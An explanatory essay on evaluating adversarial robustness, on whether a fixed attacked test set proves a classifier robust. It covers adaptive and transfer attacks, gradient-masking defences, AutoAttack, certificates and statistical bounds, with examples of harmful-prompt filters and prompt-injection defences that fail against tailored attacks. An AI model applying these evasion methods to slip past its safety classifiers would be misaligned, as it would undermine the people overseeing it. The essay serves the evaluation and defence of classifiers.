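# Is a Classifier's Stability on a Fixed Test Set Evidence of Robustness?

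## Robustness, attacks and fixed test sets

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "cat" or "lorry", or a message as "harmful request" or "harmless". People who want a different answer can alter the input, so developers collect altered inputs and count how often the model still classifies them correctly. Suppose a developer tests a classifier that screens messages to a chatbot. She takes 100 harmful requests that the classifier flags correctly, disguises each one using a published method, and finds that the classifier still flags 98.

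That result could mean that the classifier resists disguise in general, in which case a new attacker with a new method would do about as badly. It could also mean that these disguises happened not to work on this classifier, and that a different hundred would have got through. We would expect a score of 98 in either case. To judge which explanation is closer to the truth, we need to know how the developer got her disguises and what else anyone has tried.

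### What an attacker may do

Researchers have studied the problem longest with images, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. A blurred photograph that a classifier gets wrong is an ordinary error, because nobody designed it to cause one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls altering a finished model's inputs in this way an "evasion attack", as opposed to "poisoning", where the attacker tampers with the training.

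No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything. An attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry will get the answer "lorry", and that answer will be correct. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change and know, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

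The standard image case shows what such a statement looks like. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking of image classifiers, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255. A digital image stores the strength of each colour in each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every number up or down by eight steps, about 3% of the scale. The limit is low enough that the right answer should stay the same. RobustBench also assumes that the attacker knows the classifier completely, which researchers call a white-box setting; a black-box attacker sees at most the classifier's responses. Success means any wrong answer. (A targeted attack, which has to produce one chosen wrong answer, is usually harder.)

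The limit is small, but it still leaves an attacker many options. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values. A single photograph therefore has roughly 10<sup>3780</sup> permitted versions, of which any test can try only a tiny fraction.

Text has no equally convenient limit. An attacker may reword a harmful request in any way that keeps it a request for the same thing, and somebody has to judge whether a given rewording does. Carlini and colleagues describe a similar situation in malware detection, where the altered program may look very different as long as it still does its damage.

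### Accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Robust accuracy is far more demanding. An input counts only if the classifier is right on *every* version that the threat model allows. With $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes,

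$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

If even one allowed change to an input produces a wrong answer, the minimum is 0 and the classifier gets no credit for that input.

Computing this exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. Testers instead run some attack $A$, which turns each $x_i$ into one altered input $A(x_i)$, and measure accuracy on the results. Papers usually call this figure "robust accuracy" too. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, for example, Croce and Hein (2020) count the points for which their attack found no adversarial example. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

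The attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define it for untargeted attacks as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack, among those it got right before:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i))\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i\}}.$$

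Take ten photographs, of which the classifier gets nine right. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack then spoils two of the nine, and the tenth stays wrong. Accuracy under this attack is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the attack success rate is 2 out of 9, or 22%. (Other papers choose another denominator: the formula in Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divides all wrong answers by all inputs, which gives 30% here unless the tester first removes the photograph that was wrong from the start.)

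Suppose a second attack spoils three of the nine, including one that the first attack had already spoiled. Accuracy under the second attack alone is 60%, but only five photographs survive both attacks, so the better estimate of robust accuracy is 50%. If one of those five has an allowed version that would fool the classifier but that neither attack found, the true robust accuracy is 40%. These figures all describe the same classifier and differ only in how thoroughly the allowed versions were searched.

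### Who fixes the attacked inputs, and when

A static test uses attacked inputs that were fixed in advance, without regard to the classifier being tested. The developer's 100 disguised requests were a static test. Most benchmarks for prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in material that a language model will read, are also static. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes static benchmarks as ones in which the attack strings are fixed before the defence goes into use. Static tests are easy to run, anyone can repeat them, and every classifier gets the same inputs. They are also commonly used to evaluate language model defences, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that near-zero attack success rates from such weak testing mostly did not stay near zero when attacks were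 tailored to the defence.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a surrogate, a different classifier that he controls, and then uses them on the target. In the strict version that Wang and colleagues study, he has full access to the surrogate and none to the target, not even to its outputs. Transfer attacks can work because separately trained networks often share weak spots. The categories overlap, because images from a transfer attack become a static test once someone saves and shares them.

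With an adaptive attack, the order is reversed and the classifier comes first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. Every classifier is then tested on inputs made for it. Carlini and colleagues add that running a stock attack at its default settings is not enough, and that the tester has to ask why the defence might stop the attack and change the attack accordingly.

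The three give different scores because of how a typical image attack works. For each number in the image, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering it makes a wrong answer more likely. He moves all the numbers a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. If he does the calculation on the target itself, each step leads towards an image that the target misclassifies. Using a surrogate instead, he ends up with an image that the surrogate misclassifies but the target may still classify correctly.

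Dong and colleagues ran one attack of this type both ways on CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 limit. An ordinary network with no defence, 92.6% accurate on clean images, kept 70.3% accuracy against transferred images and 0.0% against images built on itself. A network trained with TRADES, a method that uses attacked images during training, kept 72.2% and 56.8%. On the transfer test, then, a network with no robustness at all against this attack came within two points of one that had a good deal. (The two did not even face the same transferred images. The researchers used the TRADES network as the surrogate for attacking the undefended one, and needed another surrogate for TRADES.)

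The choice of surrogate can matter as much. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random AI-generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the detector always ranks the real image as more suspicious. Here are the results for one detector, which they label W20.

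| Images W20 had to judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.99 |
| Attacked via a detector built on CLIP, a general image-and-text model | 0.94 |
| Attacked via the six other detectors jointly | 0.26 |
| Attacked via a close relative of W20 | 0.01 |
| Attacked via W20 itself | 0.00 |

Someone who built a fixed test set from the CLIP-based detector would have concluded that W20 was almost immune. The amount of distortion does not explain the damage, because random noise within the same limits cut the detectors' AUROC by only 10 to 16% on average, depending on the limit, while joint attacks built without the detector under test cut it by 65 to 87%. Eddoubi and colleagues later published their own fixed set of attacked images. They say that a detector that fails on it lacks robustness, but that a good score is only "a favorable but not conclusive signal".

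### Other attacks, other data, other classifiers

People draw at least three conclusions from a figure like the 98 flagged requests, often together. They infer that the classifier will hold up against other attacks, and that it will do as well on other data, meaning different harmful requests under the same disguises. If a rival classifier flagged only 93, they also infer that theirs is more robust. Any of these conclusions can be true while the others are false, and they call for different evidence.

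Evidence of robustness to other attacks has to come from attacks outside the original suite, preferably adaptive ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a filter for harmful prompts that, at its default threshold, caught all 60 prompts carrying a suffix of odd-looking tokens and all 100 prompts written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. At that threshold it caught none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that restructures the request, though a much more sensitive threshold caught all of them. A developer who had tested only on suffixes and Base64 would have recorded 160 out of 160, and testing more suffixes would not have revealed the failure on DrAttack.

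Generalising to other data takes fresh inputs, with the attack run again on each of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, keep this apart from the question of other attacks by changing one thing at a time. They test image classifiers on new or degraded photographs under the attack used in training, and separately on the familiar photographs under attacks that played no part in training. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against small per-pixel changes, accuracy under attack fell by 18 percentage points on average in both cases. The equal averages hide some very unequal classifiers:

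| Accuracy under attack | Standard test | New data | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier ranked 1st on the standard test | 70.8% | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| Classifier ranked 70th on the standard test | 53.8% | 32.5% | 46.2% |

The leader stays well ahead on new data but falls well behind on new attacks. This pair is unusual, since Li and colleagues found that rankings mostly held up. Their finding means that classifiers can keep their order even when their scores drop a long way.

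A defence that does better on static tests can do worse against an adaptive attacker. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training language models to resist attack. These defences are built into the model rather than being separate classifiers, but the same reasoning applies. On GPT-OSS-20B, one method, BCT, did better on the static tests, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against the other method.

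A fixed test set may unintentionally favour one classifier over another. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments on 18 pretrained language models, using test sets filtered to be hard for one chosen model. The filtering disproportionately lowered the performance of models built on the same pretrained base as the chosen one, and the ranking of the models changed depending on which one was chosen. To show that one classifier is more robust than another, a tester needs the same threat model for both and attacks fitted to each with equal care.

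## What a failed attack can and cannot prove

A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can run through the classifier to confirm the error. After a failed attack, the tester knows only that the altered inputs she tried did not fool the classifier, and she tried just a few of those allowed.

Suppose a suite contains the attacks $A_1,\dots,A_k$, all of which stay within the threat model. An input survives the suite if the classifier is right on all $k$ altered versions. The measured figure is then

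$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\le k}\mathbf{1}[f(A_j(x_i))=y_i]\;\ge\;\text{robust accuracy}.$$

The inequality holds because robust accuracy takes the minimum over every allowed version, including the suite's $k$ versions. For the same reason, adding an attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

A stronger attack can greatly reduce a defence's measured accuracy. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) ran three attacks on one published defence for CIFAR-10. The attack its developers had used left it with 32.32% accuracy, a second attack with 8.16%, and a third with 0.71%. All three are correct upper bounds on the defence's robust accuracy, but only the last is close to the true value.

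An attacker needs only one example to refute the claim that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer on a given photograph. Proving the claim by attack alone would require trying all 10<sup>3780</sup> allowed versions of the photograph. A single success may not refute a claim about accuracy across many photographs. In a test on 10,000 photographs, each photograph on which an attack succeeds lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a claim of 60% robust accuracy on those photographs is refuted only when measured accuracy drops below 60%.

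### When failure is still evidence

How much a failed attack should count depends on what the same attack would have done to a weak classifier. Take a yes-or-no claim, such as "robust accuracy on these inputs is at least 50%", and say that a suite breaks the classifier if it pushes the measured figure below 50%. If the claim is true, no suite can do this. If it is false, the suite does it with some probability, which we can call its power. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the claim is true after the suite has failed:

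$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{1}{1-\text{power}}.$$

Suppose that one in ten classifiers of this kind is robust, so the prior odds of robustness are 1 to 9. If an attack suite with power 0.9 fails, the odds rise to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If a suite with power 0.2 fails, the odds rise only to 1.25 to 9, or about 12%, so the tester has learned almost nothing.

| Power of the failed suite | Chance of robustness, from a 10% prior | Chance of robustness, from a 1% prior |
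|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

The pessimistic column is plausible. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had proposed hundreds of defences for neural networks, but that only a handful were as robust as claimed. They attributed this mainly to weak attacks, which had made the other defences look robust.

A second attack suite helps only if it would break weak classifiers that survived the first. Two failed suites with power 0.9 multiply the odds of robustness by 100 if their failures are independent. If the second suite is a light rewording of the first, it hardly changes the odds. So a thousand more disguises of the same type would add little to the developer's evidence from her 98 flagged requests.

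A suite's power also depends on the classifier. A suite that breaks most undefended classifiers may have almost no power against one trained on that suite, because the training removes the failures the suite detects, whether or not others remain. This problem is especially likely with a published static test.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

A tester can test the power of an attack suite by checking whether it finds a weakness that she knows is there. Zimmermann and colleagues built such a test. Most image classifiers use many layers to turn an image into a list of numerical features, then a simple last layer to turn the features into a class. The researchers keep the feature layers, replace the last one, and repeat the following steps for each test image.

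1. They take the image and, for most defences, 999 random altered versions from inside the allowed limit. They add one version from the very edge, with every number moved as far as the threat model permits.
2. They train a new last layer to put the edge version in one class and all the others in a second class. If it cannot separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
3. The modified classifier now gives the edge version a different answer from the original image. An adversarial example therefore exists by construction.
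4. They run the attack from the original evaluation on the modified classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

The researchers also make a similar number of purely random tries. If these often succeed, the test is so easy that passing it shows little. They make it harder by shifting the dividing line between the two classes towards the edge version, which shrinks the region of wrong answers.

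They applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring the attack to succeed on 95% of them. Stronger attacks broke all 13 defences, either before this study or during it. The original attacks failed the test in 11 cases. One of these attacks found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time in the test. The measured accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

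Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack could pass the basic test while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a second version in which the attack must find an example that the detector *does* reject. One original attack, which targeted only the classifier, succeeded 26% of the time in the basic test and 63% in the second version.

The test makes errors in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the classifier's own prediction instead of the right answer, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test missed this error because the modified classifier is always right on the original image. In the other, random tries succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences, probably because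 better attacks were available. The improved attacks passed in 9 of 13 cases and the original ones in 2 of 13.

A pass is therefore moderate evidence, based on a small sample, that an attack is adequate. The pass rate is also not a direct substitute for power in the odds formula, because a natural weakness may be harder to find than a planted one. A classifier without a replaceable last layer needs its own test.

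### No successes in 300 tries

Sometimes a tester can put a number on a clean record. Suppose every try succeeds with the same unknown chance $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 tries succeeds, the bound is about 1%, so the chance of success per try could still be just under 1%. At 1% per try, an attacker who makes 300 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because $1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$. The success rate reported for a classifier therefore depends on how many tries the tester allows. To show with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries, the tester would need about 17,500 tries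 without a success.

The calculation assumes independent tries. Three hundred spellings of one disguise may be closer to a single try than to 300.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester drew from. If we treat the 160 suffix and Base64 prompts that Reflex-Guard caught as independent draws, the bound on the attacker's success rate is just under 2% for that mixture of prompts. The filter failed completely on DrAttack, but this does not conflict with the bound, because the mixture contained no DrAttack prompts.

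Random testing can miss errors that an attacker would find. Suppose a tester tries 100,000 random allowed versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph and the classifier gets them all right. She can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than 0.003% of the allowed versions, but that could still be around 10<sup>3775</sup> images. An attacker needs to find only one of them, and calculates which way to change each pixel value instead of choosing at random. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), also notes that adversarial changes take little computation to find, yet people rarely encounter them by chance.

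### Certificates

Random sampling can support a much stronger conclusion if the classifier itself uses it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this with any base classifier. Their "smoothed" classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where each number in the image runs from 0 to 1.

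If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies shift with it. The new cloud of copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose votes fastest. It is one that separates the two classes by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. Even in this worst case, the winning class keeps its lead for every shift shorter than

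$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the share of any other class. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$. The length of a shift is its $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number.

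Let $\sigma=0.5$, and suppose that at least 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat". No other class can then have more than 10%, and

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64.$$

An attacker with this allowance could change one number in the image by 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred numbers by 16 steps each. The smoothed classifier will still label the image "cat" whatever method the attacker uses, including methods not yet invented. A proof that no change within a stated size alters the classifier's label for a given input is called a certificate.

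The proof has a small statistical gap, because nobody can calculate a large network's vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993. This is the zero-success formula again, with 0.1% in place of 5%. Its assumptions hold here because the tester generates the same noise that the theorem covers. The resulting radius, about $3.8\sigma$, is the largest that 100,000 copies can certify. The procedure took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

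Other certificates need no sampling. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose class scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the input moves. If that rate is $L$ and the winning class leads by a margin $M$, no shift of $\ell_2$ length below $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the predicted class. Without a known rate, a large lead does not guarantee robustness. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07.

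Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which the tester can also prove stability at the chosen radius. Most practical methods are cautious and may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. On a given test set, then, and for the same allowed changes,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{robust accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

### What a certificate leaves open

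A certificate covers one kind of change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a guarantee in one norm can shrink sharply in another. For example, if the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the cat's radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to about 3/255 to each, well short of the usual 8/255. They add that such guarantees are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate that counts edits to the input. A harmful request rewritten from scratch may be dozens of edits away from the original, and so may fall outside the certificate.

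Each certificate also applies to only one input, and it guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, whether or not that answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for everything, which would be certified on every input and still be useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, for the wrong class. This does no harm on a test set, because testers know the right answers and count only correct predictions. In use, the right answers are unknown, so an operator cannot tell from a certificate whether an input is genuine.

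Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, because users will read too much into the word "guarantee". They accept that a certificate can still improve security. They object to how people present and use certificates, which does not affect the lower bound on a test set.

A bound can be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues report a case in which researchers exploited errors in a certifier, which then rated a model robust on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Attacks found more adversarial examples within the certified distance than would be possible if that figure were correct.

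### The gap between proof and measurement

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both bounds on the same networks. These are two of its results for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, designed to make proofs easier | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| EDAC, which trains on attacked images | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |

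For the MTL-IBP network, proof and attack together show that robust accuracy on the test images is between 35.41% and 36.02%. No future attack can move it outside that range. The trade-off is that the network misclassifies nearly half of all unattacked images. The EDAC network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 42.48%. The lower bound is near zero because the proof program failed to certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, which does not mean that the network is fragile.

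The gap between the best measured result and the best certified result is wider. Brau and colleagues put the highest measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained with 300 million generated images. They do not state the size of the allowed change, but if it is the usual 8/255, this is about 39 points above the best certified figure in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. The difference may come partly from real robustness that nobody can yet prove and partly from undiscovered weaknesses.

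Certified figures are higher for smaller changes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.42. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% at a radius of 0.5. Neither figure is comparable with the 35.41%, because a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2/255 per number when every number in the image may change.

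On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, using a network with two billion parameters and no sampling. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% of a sample of 500 images at the same radius using randomised smoothing, with a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate.

Most language models use another design, the transformer, whose central component, attention, has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for the usual image networks. Testers of transformer text classifiers still have to rely mainly on attacks, so they need to know how strong those attacks are.

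## Published defences tested again with stronger attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that researchers had shown to be ineffective by 2025. Most had good published scores, usually against attacks that their own developers had chosen and run. The retests show how often such scores hold up against a stronger attack and what went wrong in the original tests.

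### Defences that hid the gradient

The usual image attack follows the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel value would affect the chance of a wrong answer. Some defences make the gradient unusable, but the adversarial examples still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave this problem its name in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They retested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, and none came with a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which arose in three ways:

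- Some defences cleaned up the image first, using a step that has no meaningful gradient. The researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which was close enough to the truth.
- Some altered the image or the network at random, so that each calculation pointed in a different direction. Averaging over many random draws solved this.
- Some passed the image through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Here the researchers restated the problem so that the calculation avoided the loop.

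These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two.

The study also lists several warning signs. One is that an attacker who knows less about the classifier does better than one who knows everything. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A third is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit. He could simply replace the picture, so the attack must be faulty.

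Developers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost none had done so in 2017, but about a third had in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve confirmed the results.

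One of the thirteen had a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labelled an image "cat", the cat detector could reject it. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that this defence would hold, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, when only the detector for the predicted class matters. The retest targeted one wrong class at a time, trying to fool both the classifier and that class's detector. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and for a second version of the defence from 55% to 37%.

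In another case, the developers had written their own version of a standard attack and left out a step, so their attack hardly changed the image when the classifier was confident. Tramèr and colleagues built a new attack that reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The developers in both cases had run adaptive attacks, as the guidelines recommend, but the attacks were too weak.

### AutoAttack

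Croce and Hein tried to take the choice of attack away from developers. Their AutoAttack, published in 2020, is a set of four attacks whose settings are the same for every classifier:

- **APGD-CE** follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the right answer a low probability. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps helped, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size.
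- **Targeted APGD-DLR** moves in the same way but follows a different loss, explained below. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradient at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

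An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein combine the attacks image by image because a single attack can fail badly on a particular classifier, and two attacks with similar overall success may succeed on different images. Three of their CIFAR-10 results show both effects. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

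| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |

A tester who ran only APGD-CE would have rated the first defence as excellent, although it has no robustness. Against k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to make gradients useless, FAB found no adversarial examples and the gradient-free Square Attack was the most effective. On the third defence, no single attack reduced accuracy below 31.19%, but the four together reduced it to 29.35% because some images that withstood FAB were misclassified under other attacks.

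Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers that involved no randomness, robust accuracy was below the published figure. It was more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8. In the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the classifier's developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. For defences that do use randomness, AutoAttack averages its gradients over 20 draws. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine of these tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

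The median fall among the 49 was only about 4 points, so many of the published figures were roughly right. The large errors did a lot of damage to comparisons, however. These four classifiers were all tested on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit:

| Training method | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (another model) | 66.9% | 26.93% |
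| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Anyone choosing by the published figures would have picked one of the first two classifiers, which are the two weakest. Each developer had used different attacks, and the classifiers with the highest scores had been tested with the least effective ones.

### How multiplying the scores can stop an attack

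One example from Croce and Hein shows especially clearly how a classifier can look robust without being so. An image classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and answers with the class that scores highest. To turn the scores into probabilities, it computes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image $x$ with right answer $y$ is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

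$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The multipliers in the gradient are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04, so the attacker learns to lower the cat score and raise the others.

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the highest score highest for every image, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before. But the probability of "dog" for this photograph falls to about $e^{-200}$, or 10<sup>−87</sup>. The arithmetic that most networks use cannot store a positive number smaller than about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the computer rounds the probabilities to 1, 0 and 0. All three multipliers then become zero, which makes the gradient zero, and the attack does not change the image.

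Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, whose scores happened to be very large. A standard gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack worked far better. On the full test set, the unmodified classifier got 81.30% of images right without an attack, 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.22% under all four attacks. (Its developers had published 43.17%, so this particular failure had not misled them.)

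The original and rescaled classifiers have the same robust accuracy, because robust accuracy depends only on a classifier's decisions, which rescaling does not change. Yet the attack gave them very different scores. The apparent robustness therefore depended on the attack as well as the classifier, and no one could have told from the 79.67% alone whether the classifier was robust or the attack had stalled.

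The DLR loss (short for "difference of logits ratio") avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph this is $-(3-1)/(3-0)=-2/3$. After multiplying by 100 it is $-200/300$, which is still $-2/3$. AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula with the same property. Across the 49 classifiers, APGD-DLR was never as much as 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points worse.

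### Defences that need their own attack

AutoAttack became a standard test, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. But its settings are fixed, so a developer can overcome it without making the classifier robust. Tramèr and colleagues state informally that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. For example, multiplying the classifier's scores by 100 stops APGD-CE without making the classifier robust. They therefore use earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks on earlier defences, only as a sanity check.

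They also compared their results with AutoAttack's on four defences that both studies had tested. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's components, on k-winners-take-all with twice the queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though on a sample of only 500 images. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

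The pattern has continued with newer defences. Diffusion-based purification uses an image-generating model to remove noise from a picture before classification. The process has many steps and takes a lot of memory, so some earlier evaluators only approximated its gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that two such defences, DiffPure and GDMP, did worse than claimed when the attack used exact gradients and averaged over the defences' randomness. It also questions whether AutoAttack is reliable for defences of this type.

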